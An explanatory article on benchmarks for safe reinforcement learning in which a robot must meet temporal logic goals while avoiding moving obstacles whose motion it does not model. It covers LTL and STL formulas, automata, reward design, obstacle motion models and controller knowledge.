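# Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning with temporal logic goals and unmodelled moving obstacles

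## What such a benchmark contains

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that the program rarely or never does certain forbidden things. A benchmark for it is a simulated test with fixed rules, in which different controllers attempt the same task and a scoring program counts successes and violations. Some of these benchmarks add two conditions. The first is that the designer writes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "visit the blue region, then the green one, and never touch the obstacle". The second is that at least one obstacle, such as a ship steered by another crew, moves by a rule that the controller does not have.

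In a small example, a disc-shaped robot with a radius of 0.2 m and a top speed of 1 m/s starts somewhere in a 10 m by 10 m arena. It must visit a blue region and then a green one without ever touching a second disc, which has a radius of 0.3 m and moves around the arena at up to 0.6 m/s. Each time step is 0.1 s, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps (100 s).

The robot therefore covers at most 0.1 m in a step and the obstacle at most 0.06 m. They touch when their centres are within 0.5 m of each other. Since the robot's centre cannot come closer than 0.2 m to a wall, its longest straight trip is the diagonal of a 9.6 m square, about 13.6 m, which takes 136 steps at top speed. Two such trips use less than a third of the time limit, so distance alone cannot explain a timeout in this arena. A robot that runs out of time has waited too long, lost its way or found the obstacle in its path.

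### States, policies and episodes

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a suite of environments for temporal logic tasks, defines an MDP as six items, (S, A, P, R, γ, ρ₀). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. R assigns a reward to each transition, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the arena, a state holds the positions of both discs and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the obstacle's heading. An action is a velocity command to the robot.

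A policy is the rule by which the controller turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. Usually it is a neural network. Learning adjusts the network to increase the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The choice of γ matters a good deal in a task as long as this one. A reward that arrives after 250 steps counts for about 8% of its undiscounted value with γ = 0.99, and about 61% with γ = 0.998. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), another suite for temporal logic tasks, uses γ = 0.998 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

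An episode is one run from a starting state until the robot completes the task, a forbidden event stops it, or time runs out. Training takes many episodes. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained each method for 15 million steps. At 0.1 s per step, a physical robot would have to drive nonstop for more than 17 days to gather that much experience, and its early actions would be close to random. After training, the experimenter usually freezes the policy and measures its performance in separate evaluation episodes.

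### Why a penalty for collisions is not enough

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose the robot earns 1 for completing the task and −1 for touching the obstacle. A fast policy that completes 95% of episodes and collides in the other 5% earns 0.90 on average. A cautious policy that completes 85%, never collides and times out in the rest earns 0.85, so training favours the fast one. A larger penalty would reverse the order here, but someone has to choose its size, and the agent still learns about the penalty by colliding.

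In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent in a grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Without further protection, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that reward functions also lack the expressive power to define complex, ordered tasks formally and concisely.

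Safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) defines it strictly, as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification both during and after learning. Other researchers relax this definition in one of two ways. Some allow a small probability of violation; Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for the lava world. Others allow violations during training. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019), the robot received a penalty for colliding with moving obstacles during training, but a collision ended the episode only during evaluation.

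The appropriate version depends on where training takes place. A simulated collision harms nobody, so a policy that learns in simulation and then stops learning needs to be safe only after training. This is the common case, and Krasowski and Althoff (2024) point out in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* that researchers mainly train and test these agents in simulation because random exploration is inherently unsafe. A robot that keeps learning on a factory floor must meet the strict version. A benchmark must specify which phase its violation count covers, since a controller can do well in one phase and badly in the other.

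### The parts of a benchmark

A complete benchmark of this kind has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Shape, speed limits, response to commands | Disc, 0.2 m radius, up to 1 m/s |
| Labelled regions | Which statements about the current state are true | "In blue", "in green", "touching the obstacle" |
| Specification | The task and the safety requirement, as a formula | Blue, then green, and never touch |
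| Moving obstacles | Their number, size and the code that moves them | One disc, 0.3 m radius, up to 0.6 m/s |
| Declared knowledge | What the controller may observe and assume | The obstacle's present position and top speed |
| Comparison controllers | What a new method has to beat | For instance, a learner with only a collision penalty |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, violation or neither | Shares of episodes with each outcome |

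The labels link the simulator to the formula. An atomic proposition is a true-or-false statement about the current state, and the labelling function is the code that determines which propositions hold at each step. The formula applies to the resulting sequence of labels. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) refer to steps, while those in signal temporal logic (STL) refer to real-valued signals and time windows.

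Comparison controllers are most useful when they isolate one component. Li and Belta trained four versions of their system: the learner alone, with a safety filter, with a component that steers towards the next goal, and with both. All four reached similar final returns, so comparing returns alone would not have shown the differences in how often they broke the safety constraints during training.

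The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the robot breaks the safety part of the specification. An overly cautious controller can score well on this measure alone, since a robot that spends all 100 seconds backing away from the obstacle may never touch it but also never reach blue. Guo and colleagues therefore report three shares for tasks of finite length: episodes that satisfy the formula, those that violate it, and those that do neither before time runs out.

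A fair comparison depends on declaring what each controller knows about the obstacles, which is easy to leave implicit. A controller that knows an obstacle's route can plan precisely around it, while one that knows only its top speed must avoid everywhere the obstacle might go. If a results table compares the two without noting this, the results reflect the difference in information as much as the difference in method.

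### What "unmodelled" means

An obstacle is unmodelled when its law of motion is missing from the model that the controller plans with or that someone uses to verify it. The simulator still contains that law as code. The same obstacle can be modelled for one controller and unmodelled for another, because their models may differ.

Li and Belta make this distinction by splitting the transition probabilities into a known part and an unknown part. The known part is the robot's own motion, ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, where s is the state, a is the action, and f and g are functions the designer can write down. The unknown part covers the surroundings and has no formula. Although the obstacles were unmodelled, the controller could still observe them. Its state had 13 continuous dimensions: three for the robot's position and orientation, six for the positions of three goal regions, and four for the positions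 of two moving obstacles.

At the opposite end, *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) includes the obstacle's dynamics in the state space and computes a probability of safety for robot and obstacle together. That obstacle is fully modelled, though its motion may be partly random. In the intermediate case, the controller knows limits on the obstacle's motion but not the law that governs it. Krasowski and Althoff describe the other vessel only by a maximum speed and a maximum acceleration, and compute every position it could reach within those limits. The obstacle in the arena is also an intermediate case, since the controller knows only that its centre will be within 0.06 m of its current position after one step and within 0.6 m after one second.

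A guarantee, meaning a proved statement that holds if its assumptions hold, needs some limit of this sort. An obstacle that could move at any speed could reach the robot within a single step, whatever the robot did. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for grid worlds, where hard guarantees with moving obstacles require a prediction that covers every possible move, for example by assuming that an obstacle moves at most one cell. Proving that the robot avoids contact therefore requires some assumption about how even an "unmodelled" obstacle moves.

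Two other kinds of unknowns often go by similar names. One concerns the robot itself, whose wheels may slip or motors respond late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) addresses this by fitting a statistical model to the system's dynamics. Its obstacle tests use stationary rectangles, so success in them is not evidence that the method can handle moving obstacles.

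The other is a failure of sensing. The controller cannot detect an obstacle behind a wall or beyond the sensor's range, even if it knows the obstacle's exact schedule. Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by using one variant that shortens the agent's sensing range and another that makes the coloured zones move. A benchmark that combined all these difficulties would be more realistic, but the experimenter would have to guess what caused a collision.

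### From single scenes to shared suites

In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues brought shielding into reinforcement learning. A shield replaces any action that would endanger the safety specification. One of their tests closely resembles the arena: a robot on a 15 by 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. They computed the shield in under two seconds, but it relied on a precise abstraction of the environment, so the opponent was modelled. The temporal logic covered only the crashes, and the robot received a reward for visiting the regions in order. They say the main downside of their approach is that it needs some approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that this is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

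A year later Li and Belta wrote the task itself in temporal logic and left the obstacles' motion unknown. Their robot had to visit one of two goal regions and then a third, staying inside a straight channel until it reached the third. In their simulations, a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that restricts the robot's commands so that it stays in a safe set, kept the robot in the channel throughout learning. It gave no protection against the two moving obstacles, which the robot learned to avoid through a reward for keeping its distance. In one sample run without the learned policy, the barrier function held the robot at the edge of the channel, where an obstacle hit it. The theory behind the barrier function covers only the channel, so the evidence for obstacle avoidance is a learning curve and 20 evaluation trials.

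Krasowski and Althoff closed part of that gap in 2024. They proved that their controller complies with traffic rules written in temporal logic while encountering another vessel that it can neither command nor predict exactly. Their agent never collided in the simulated encounters. The result holds for two vessels on open water, with no static obstacles and no error in observing the other vessel. Their method for finding permitted manoeuvres is specific to that application.

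Each of these teams built its own scene, so their results are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the lack of a standard benchmark was holding the field back. In September, Jackermeier and colleagues added that differences in environments, evaluation protocols and low-level code made it unclear whether reported gains came from the algorithms or from the set-up.

Each later suite lacks part of the combination of temporal logic goals, unmodelled moving obstacles and controllers with guarantees. Jaxolotl has the goals, but its zones don't move and its six methods are learned policies without safety proofs. SpecRLBench has the goals and its zones can move, so a zone that the robot must avoid can serve as a moving obstacle, but its five comparison methods also lack proofs. Jackermeier and colleagues note that Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, two older libraries for safe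 reinforcement learning, have no built-in way to represent tasks that extend over time.

MiniGridSafe, the collection of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer introduced in June 2026, comes closest on the safety side. Its shields come with proofs, and a user can place an adversary on the grid. The software translates the grid into a game in which the adversary always makes the worst move for the agent, so the proof does not depend on the route that the adversary actually patrols. This makes the adversary close to an unmodelled obstacle with known limits on its movement. But the formula requires only that the adversary not catch the agent, and the goal is expressed as an ordinary reward. The software also generates the model from the environment's own definition, so the assumed moves always match the real ones, and the benchmark cannot show what happens when an assumption about the obstacle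 is wrong.

None of these suites offers all three ingredients, though one of the many robot control simulators built for other purposes may well do so. A researcher starting from the suites above has to combine the ingredients, either by running a controller that has a proof in SpecRLBench's moving zones, or by writing an ordered goal for MiniGridSafe and giving its adversary moves that the generated model leaves out.

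## Writing the goal as a formula that a program can check

The instruction "visit blue, then green, and never touch the obstacle" is clear enough to a person, but a scoring program also needs rules for whether the robot may cross green on its way to blue, and whether a collision counts when it happens in the same step as the arrival. A temporal logic formula specifies both rules, but they are not always the ones its writer intended.

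### Linear temporal logic

The arena needs three atomic propositions. "Blue" and "green" hold when the robot's centre lies in the region of that colour, and "hit" holds when the two discs touch. The labelling function turns a run into a sequence of sets of these propositions, such as {}, {blue}, {}, {green}. LTL formulas describe such sequences.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds every formula from atomic propositions and the operators "not", "and", "next" and "until", and derives the other operators from these.

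| Formula | Holds at step t if |
|---|---|
| a | the proposition a is among the labels at step t |
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold at step t |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at step t |
| ◯φ (next) | φ holds at step t + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step i, no earlier than t, and φ holds at every step from t to i − 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step t or later |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at step t and at every later step |

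A run satisfies a formula that holds at its first step. A natural first attempt at the arena's task is

¬hit U (blue ∧ (¬hit U green)).

The robot must avoid contact until it is in blue, and from there avoid contact until it is in green. The formula allows it to cross green on the way to blue, as long as it returns to green afterwards. To forbid green before blue, a designer can replace the first "¬hit" with "(¬hit ∧ ¬green)". If the order does not matter, the designer can join two formulas of this shape with "or". *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such a formula for a robot that must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order without picking up a yellow one.

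### The automaton and the memory it adds

A program can check the formula during a run by translating it into a finite automaton, a small set of states with a rule for moving between them as each set of labels arrives. The arena's automaton has four states: seeking blue, seeking green, accepted and rejected.

It starts in "seeking blue" and stays there while the robot is outside blue and touches nothing. When the robot enters blue without contact, the automaton moves to "seeking green". From there, arrival in green leads to "accepted", and contact anywhere outside green leads to "rejected". Contact before blue also leads to "rejected". The automaton never leaves "accepted" or "rejected", because no later event can change either verdict. (These rules assume that blue and green do not overlap.)

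Suppose the two regions are 0.2 m apart, so the robot can cross the gap in a few steps, and the obstacle reaches the robot just as it enters the green region.

| Step | Labels | State under the first formula | State under the repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | seeking blue | seeking blue |
| 1 | none | seeking blue | seeking blue |
| 2 | blue | seeking green | seeking green |
| 3 | none | seeking green | seeking green |
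| 4 | none | seeking green | seeking green |
| 5 | green, hit | accepted | rejected |

The first formula accepts a run that ends in a collision. "Until" constrains only the steps before the one in which its right-hand side comes true, so "¬hit U green" places no condition on the step of arrival. A learner that gets its reward from this automaton has no reason to avoid a collision on its last step. The repair is to require both things at once:

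¬hit U (blue ∧ (¬hit U (green ∧ ¬hit))).

The step of arrival in blue does not need this repair, because the inner "until" already applies from that step. The simulator can still reintroduce the fault if it ends the episode on reaching green before it tests for contact.

The automaton also provides memory that the policy needs. Suppose the robot is halfway between the green and blue regions. It should drive to green if it has already visited blue, and to blue otherwise. The discs may be in the same places in both cases, so a policy that observes only the discs cannot distinguish the two cases. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the best policy for an LTL goal depends in general on the history of the run.

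The usual solution is to give the policy the pair (s, q), where s is the simulator's state and q is the automaton's. At each step, the simulator produces the next s, and the automaton's rules produce the next q from the labels. Bozkurt and colleagues call the result a product MDP. The pair holds all the memory the task requires, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can be optimal in the product MDP. In the arena, q adds one bit during the run, which records whether the robot has been to blue.

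None of this requires a model of the obstacle, since the automaton depends only on the formula. But the automaton state q tracks only progress on the task, so if the policy cannot observe the obstacle's heading, adding q to the state does not reveal it.

### What a finite run can settle

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but an episode in the arena stops after 1,000 steps. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use three verdicts for a finite run. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and undecided otherwise.

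These verdicts correspond to the three outcomes of an episode. An episode is a success if the automaton reaches "accepted", a violation if it reaches "rejected", and a timeout if it is still seeking blue or green at the last step. A timeout is evidence of neither success nor violation, because the robot might have finished or crashed one step later. It can also be the most common outcome. When Guo and colleagues tested the method LTL2Action on unfamiliar formulas in their coloured-zone environment, it succeeded in 4% of episodes, violated the formula in 40%, and did neither in the remaining 56%.

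A designer can also make the time limit part of the task. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) attaches a horizon to a formula, so a run satisfies the formula only if it completes the task within that horizon. A timeout then counts as a failure of the task, but it still should not be counted in the violation rate.

Whether a finite run can settle a formula depends on the formula's operators. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it does so by some finite step. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is co-safe is computationally hard, but *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives a simple sufficient test. The test moves every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. If the result does not contain "release", the operator from which "always" derives, the formula is co-safe. The repaired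 arena formula passes this test.

The formula F(blue ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬hit fails the test, though it seems a more literal version of "blue, then green, and never touch". No finite run can satisfy it because a collision could still happen later, so an episode can only refute an "always" formula. A program that ends the episode at green and reports success is in effect checking that no collision happens "until" green, rather than "always".

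An episode can neither confirm nor refute the formula G F blue ("infinitely often blue"), because any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies it or in a way that does not. Guo and colleagues therefore count visits to the automaton's accepting states in runs without a violation, instead of reporting a success rate for their infinite-horizon tasks. This count depends on the episode's length, so it is hard to interpret unless the length is also reported.

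A program can also compute the verdict without an automaton by using formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into whatever remains to be done. Once the robot has reached blue, the arena formula becomes ¬hit U (green ∧ ¬hit). Computer-checked proofs by Amjad and colleagues show that progression gives the correct three-valued verdict if the program simplifies the formula well enough. For example, "eventually a, or eventually not a" is true before the run begins, but each half alone is undecided, so a checker that judges the halves separately and combines the answers will miss that the whole formula is true.

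### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Written in STL, the arena's task refers to signals instead of labels, and square brackets hold each operator's time window in seconds. Suppose both regions in the arena are circles with a radius of 0.5 m. Let b be 0.5 m minus the distance from the robot's centre to the centre of blue, let g be the same for green, and let c be the clearance, which is the distance between the two discs' centres minus 0.5 m. Then

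F[0,60] (b > 0 ∧ F[0,20] (g > 0)) ∧ G[0,80] (c > 0)

requires the robot to reach blue within 60 s and green no more than 20 s later, and to avoid contact for the first 80 s.

STL also gives each run a numerical score, called robustness. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) sets out the rules. The robustness of c > 0 at time t is c(t). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the maximum over its window, and "always" takes the minimum. If the robot comes within 0.1 m of the centre of blue and then within 0.2 m of the centre of green, both within the required time, and its clearance never falls below 0.12 m, the three margins are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.12 m, so the robustness is 0.12 m. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value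 means the run violates it. Because the score is a minimum, a run with one close pass at 0.12 m gets the same score as a run with fifty such passes.

During an episode the rest of the signal is unknown, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compute an interval that must contain the final robustness. The run has already succeeded if the whole interval is above zero, and failed if the whole interval is below it. An interval that includes zero is the STL counterpart of "undecided".

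Tools can define "until" differently, so it helps to check each definition before moving a formula between them. Under Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' rule, the left-hand side must hold up to and including the final instant, so a collision on arrival would violate even the arena's first formula. The robustness rule in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) excludes the final instant, as LTL does. The run in the table above gets opposite results under these two published definitions of STL.

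LTL is the better choice when the task concerns order and avoidance, because the automaton stays small and gives a verdict at each simulator step. STL is worth the extra work when the task has deadlines, or when the experimenter wants to know how narrowly the robot avoided contact. Checking deadlines requires memory, because a rule such as "be in green within 20 s of each visit to blue" needs a clock, and may need several at once if the robot returns to blue before the first deadline passes.

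### Faults in formulas and labels

People are bad at writing these formulas and not much better at checking them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. Across two rounds, students got 47% of the answers wrong, while researchers who already knew LTL got 28% wrong. The most common error was leaving out "always". For example, writing "¬hit" instead of "G ¬hit" bans contact only in the first step. Many students also thought that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds even if ψ never happens.

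In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann showed 62 people STL specifications for a game of capture the flag and asked whether each one guaranteed a win for the blue team. Participants chose from three possible answers and averaged 45% accuracy, even though the opponents in these games did not move. They did worst on specifications that allowed blue to lose, usually failing to spot that blue could lose. Language models can draft formulas too, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that their translations need careful human supervision.

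Some faulty formulas are true of every run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) reports one from a user trained in formal logic. Asked to express that a car goes over 100 within 30 seconds and stays above it for 20, the user wrote "eventually, if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds". The whole statement is true if the speed is ever 100 or less, because the "if" part is then false. The arena's equivalent is F(blue → F green), which a robot parked outside blue satisfies in its first step.

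Other formulas can fail, but hold in some runs only because the condition they depend on never occurs. For example, "Whenever the obstacle comes within 1 m, the robot eventually gets more than 1 m away" holds in every run where the obstacle stays on the far side of the arena. Dokhanchi and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction. It is a serious risk with a moving obstacle, because a high score may only mean that the obstacle rarely came near. A benchmark can guard against this by reporting the share of episodes in which the obstacle came within 1 m.

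Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote a program that finds formulas that are always true, never true or partly redundant. It must account for how the propositions depend on each other. For example, "within 0.5 m" implies "within 1 m", and a checker that treats the two as independent will include situations that cannot occur and may therefore miss a fault. Such a program cannot check whether a sound formula is the one the designer meant. The easiest way to check that is to test the formula on a few short, handwritten runs with known verdicts, including one where the agent collides as it reaches the goal.

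Overlapping regions cause a different fault. If blue and green overlap, a robot that enters the shared part completes both visits in one step. The first formula even allows a collision in that step. Replacing "blue" with "blue ∧ ¬green" forces the robot to spend at least one step in blue but outside green. In the moving-zone variants of Guo and colleagues, zones can drift over each other, and the formulas use patterns such as "not green until yellow". This pattern accepts a robot that enters yellow at a point that green also covers, which cannot happen when the zones are fixed and separate.

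The labels can also be wrong because the program checks for contact only once per step. In the arena, the discs move at most 0.16 m relative to each other in a step. On a straight path, the worst case occurs when the discs are closest midway between two checks and just outside the contact distance of 0.5 m at both. Their closest approach is then √(0.5² − 0.08²) ≈ 0.4936 m, so the program can miss an overlap of about 6 mm. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it still violates "never touch".

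A small, fast obstacle can pass straight through the robot between two checks without producing a "hit" label. For example, a ball with a radius of 2 cm touches the robot when their centres are within 0.22 m, so the contact zone is 0.44 m across. At 5 m/s the ball moves 0.5 m per step, enough to cross the contact zone of a stationary robot undetected. Interpolating the positions between the two checks and computing the closest approach along that path solves the problem. Interpolating the distance does not work, because a straight line between two safe distances never falls below the smaller one.

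### Rewards derived from the formula

The learner still needs a numerical reward, and an obvious choice is to give 1 when the automaton reaches "accepted" and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ, a success after N steps is then worth γ^N. Suppose a careful policy always succeeds in 300 steps, while a hasty one takes 100 steps but succeeds only 70% of the time and collides in the other 30%. With γ = 0.998, the expected discounted reward is about 0.55 for the careful policy and 0.57 for the hasty one, so training favours the hasty policy.

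The order reverses once γ exceeds about 0.9982. Bozkurt and colleagues proved more generally that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, if every accepting state gives a small reward and is discounted differently, the expected return of any policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1. But in the example, the value of γ above which the better policy has the higher return depends on how long each policy takes and how often it fails, which nobody knows before training. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such rewards as proxies that match the LTL goal only in a limit that no actual setting reaches. It also recounts that an early scheme from 2014 was partly wrong, which other researchers showed with counterexamples five years later.

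Rewards for intermediate goals speed up learning but distort the total further. In the methods that Guo and colleagues compared, the agent receives 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a zone it should avoid. If the arena used this rule over a whole episode with γ = 0.998, a robot that reached blue at step 60 and hit the obstacle at step 200 would score 0.89 − 0.67 = 0.22, which is higher than the 0 for a robot that stayed safe but never reached anything.

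Robustness has the same weakness as a reward. On the clearance part alone, a policy that always keeps 0.10 m away averages 0.10, while a policy that keeps 0.30 m away in 70% of runs and overlaps the obstacle by 0.05 m in the other 30% averages 0.195. The policy that collides therefore scores higher. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai choose not to maximise expected robustness. Stopping each episode at the first contact makes the problem worse, because the overlap at that moment is at most 0.16 m, which makes every crash look mild.

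Their alternative builds on the reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward as it moves between states. They translate the STL formula into an automaton with clocks, and the policy observes a list of the clock values and automaton states that are still active. Each new deadline can add an entry. The list has a fixed length, and any entry that does not fit counts as a failure.

The experiments used five simulated control problems, mostly robot arms. The easier task was to move a point past one mark and then past another on the opposite side, without crossing fixed outer limits. The harder task added a deadline, requiring the point to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a mark. The comparison policies were trained on robustness and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or used a recurrent network. On the easier task, the reward machine satisfied the formula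 more often than these policies in four of the five problems. On the harder task, the comparison policies did much worse, while the reward machine still reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates. This is good evidence that clocks help with deadlines, but the experiments did not test moving obstacles because the forbidden areas were fixed.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai also proved that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee is of no practical use for a task like the arena's, because the robot receives no reward until it reaches green, and discounting during that time keeps the return below 1 however well it drives.

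Since none of these rewards directly measures whether a run satisfies the formula, the score should come from a separate check of the whole run. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short formulas about recent events to guide training and longer ones to judge complete episodes. Guo and colleagues set the default reward in their suite to zero and let users design their own, while the environment supplies the true labels for scoring.

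## Making the obstacles move and deciding what the controller knows

The arena's formula defines what counts as a violation, but the difficulty of avoiding one depends on the code that moves the second disc. Within the same speed limit of 0.6 m/s, a designer can make this obstacle circle in a far corner or drive straight at the robot. The designer can also choose how much information about the obstacle to give the controller, from its complete program to none.

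### Seven ways to move an obstacle

In these rules, pₖ is the position of the obstacle's centre at step k, and rₖ is the position of the robot's centre.

| Motion | Update rule in the arena |
|---|---|
| Fixed path | pₖ = w(k), where w is a stored list of positions |
| Constant velocity with bouncing | pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.1v; at a wall, the part of v that points into the wall changes sign |
| Random walk | pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + ξₖ, with a fresh random displacement ξₖ at every step |
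| Arbitrary motion under a speed limit | pₖ₊₁ is any point within 0.06 m of pₖ |
| Recorded human motion | pₖ = h(k + s), where h is a recorded track and s a random starting point in it |
| Motion that reacts to the robot | pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.1v(pₖ, rₖ); for example, v is zero while the robot is within 1.5 m |
| Adversary | pₖ₊₁ is the point within 0.06 m of pₖ that is worst for the robot |

Moving an obstacle along a fixed path tests timing, because the robot has to cross when the gap opens, but it leaves out uncertainty. If the obstacle also starts every episode at the same point on its path, the number of elapsed steps determines its position, and a policy can succeed without observing the obstacle.

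A bouncing obstacle tests simple prediction, because it moves at constant velocity between walls and two successive positions are enough to calculate that velocity. Some controllers assume this kind of motion. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) computes safe states on the assumption that obstacles ignore the robot and that a constant-velocity model predicts them adequately. Bouncing obstacles nearly match that model, so a perfect score against them is no evidence about obstacles that turn. The model still fails at a bounce, since one second after hitting a wall head-on at 0.6 m/s, an obstacle is 1.2 m from where constant velocity would have put it.

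A random walk tests how the controller reacts to motion that nobody can predict exactly, but in a large arena it is usually an easy test because the obstacle's steps tend to cancel out. If the obstacle moves 0.06 m in a new random direction at each step, its typical (root-mean-square) displacement after n steps is 0.06√n m. After 100 steps (10 s), that is 0.6 m, a tenth of the 6 m it could cover in a straight line. The obstacle stays near its starting point, and many episodes pass without an encounter. Making small random changes to its heading, instead of drawing a new direction each time, makes it travel farther.

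If an obstacle may move in any way under a speed limit, a simulator needs a further rule to choose each move. This model of motion is more useful in proofs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a notation in which a program assigns any value to a variable and then discards the runs where that value breaks a stated limit. A proof about such a program covers every permitted route, while simulated runs cover only the routes the simulator picked. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. A proof, however, cannot show that the model is realistic.

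Recorded human motion includes pauses and changes of pace that few handwritten rules produce. But the recording doesn't react, so a simulated pedestrian may walk into a robot that a real one would step around. The experimenter also has the whole recording in advance and must decide how much of the future motion the controller may see. *HumanHalo* (2025), which concerns three-dimensional navigation among people, shows that this choice can change how methods compare. With a perfect forecast of the human's motion, all the safety-aware methods performed comparably. The experimenters then made the human drift away from the forecast, at a velocity with a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. Only the variants based on reachability, which account for where the human could get to, avoided every collision while also reaching the goal faster than the competing safe methods.

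An obstacle that reacts to the robot tests interaction. If it stops whenever the robot comes near, a learner may learn that driving at people clears the way. In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, a study of safety filters for simulated quadrotors, Hu (2026) warns that a slow obstacle can restart abruptly after yielding, so a single motion limit estimated from all obstacles together may be too small for it.

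An adversary tests the worst case. The simplest version always heads for the robot, but it never guards a goal, so avoiding it doesn't prove that the robot is safe from every obstacle with the same top speed. A full adversary has to solve a game, which is most practical on a grid. *Using SyGuS to Synthesize Reactive Motion Plans* (2016) generates plans for such grids, where each adversarial obstacle has its own set of moves, and MiniGridSafe's shields also assume such an adversary. A poor result against an adversary may be weak evidence of how a robot would cope with ordinary pedestrians, who rarely try to collide with it.

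### Six levels of knowledge

A designer can send the disc round a fixed circle and still tell the controller only its top speed.

| What the controller has | Example in the arena | What this can support |
|---|---|---|
| The full law of motion | The obstacle's program, including any probabilities | An exact plan, or a computed probability of contact |
| The set of possible moves | "Stay, or move to one of four neighbouring cells" | A proof against every sequence of those moves |
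| A speed limit | "At most 0.6 m/s" | A proof against every route within the limit |
| Sample trajectories | 500 recorded runs of the obstacle | A statistical estimate for obstacles that move like the sample |
| The current position only | Two coordinates at each step | A measured success rate |
| Not even the position | No entry for the obstacle in the observation | A measured success rate, earned by habits from training |

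The third column gives the strongest claim each kind of knowledge normally allows. A learned policy may be given the obstacles' full law of motion and still come with no proof. A policy that observes only the current position can estimate velocity if it stores the previous position, so a benchmark should also specify whether the controller has memory.

The knowledge needed also depends on the safety claim. Mitsch and colleagues use an upper limit on the obstacles' speed to prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. They also prove *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to avoid it. That proof also needs the obstacles' minimum braking power and maximum reaction time.

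Neither claim means that the robot and the obstacle never touch. If the obstacle rolls into a stationary robot, this violates the arena's formula, but the proof of passive safety still holds. The scoring program should therefore record whether the robot was moving on contact.

A controller can also get partial knowledge from a map of the traffic. In some of Hu's tests, the obstacles keep to traffic lanes, and each method gets the same map of the area that the traffic can cover. The map doesn't show where an obstacle will be at a given time.

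### What a speed limit costs

Suppose the controller observes the obstacle once and then plans ahead without looking again. After t seconds, the obstacle's centre lies within 0.6t m of the observed point. To be sure of avoiding contact, which happens at 0.5 m, the robot must keep its own centre more than

0.5 + 0.6t metres

from the observed point. That distance is 1.1 m after 1 s, 1.7 m after 2 s and 3.5 m after 5 s.

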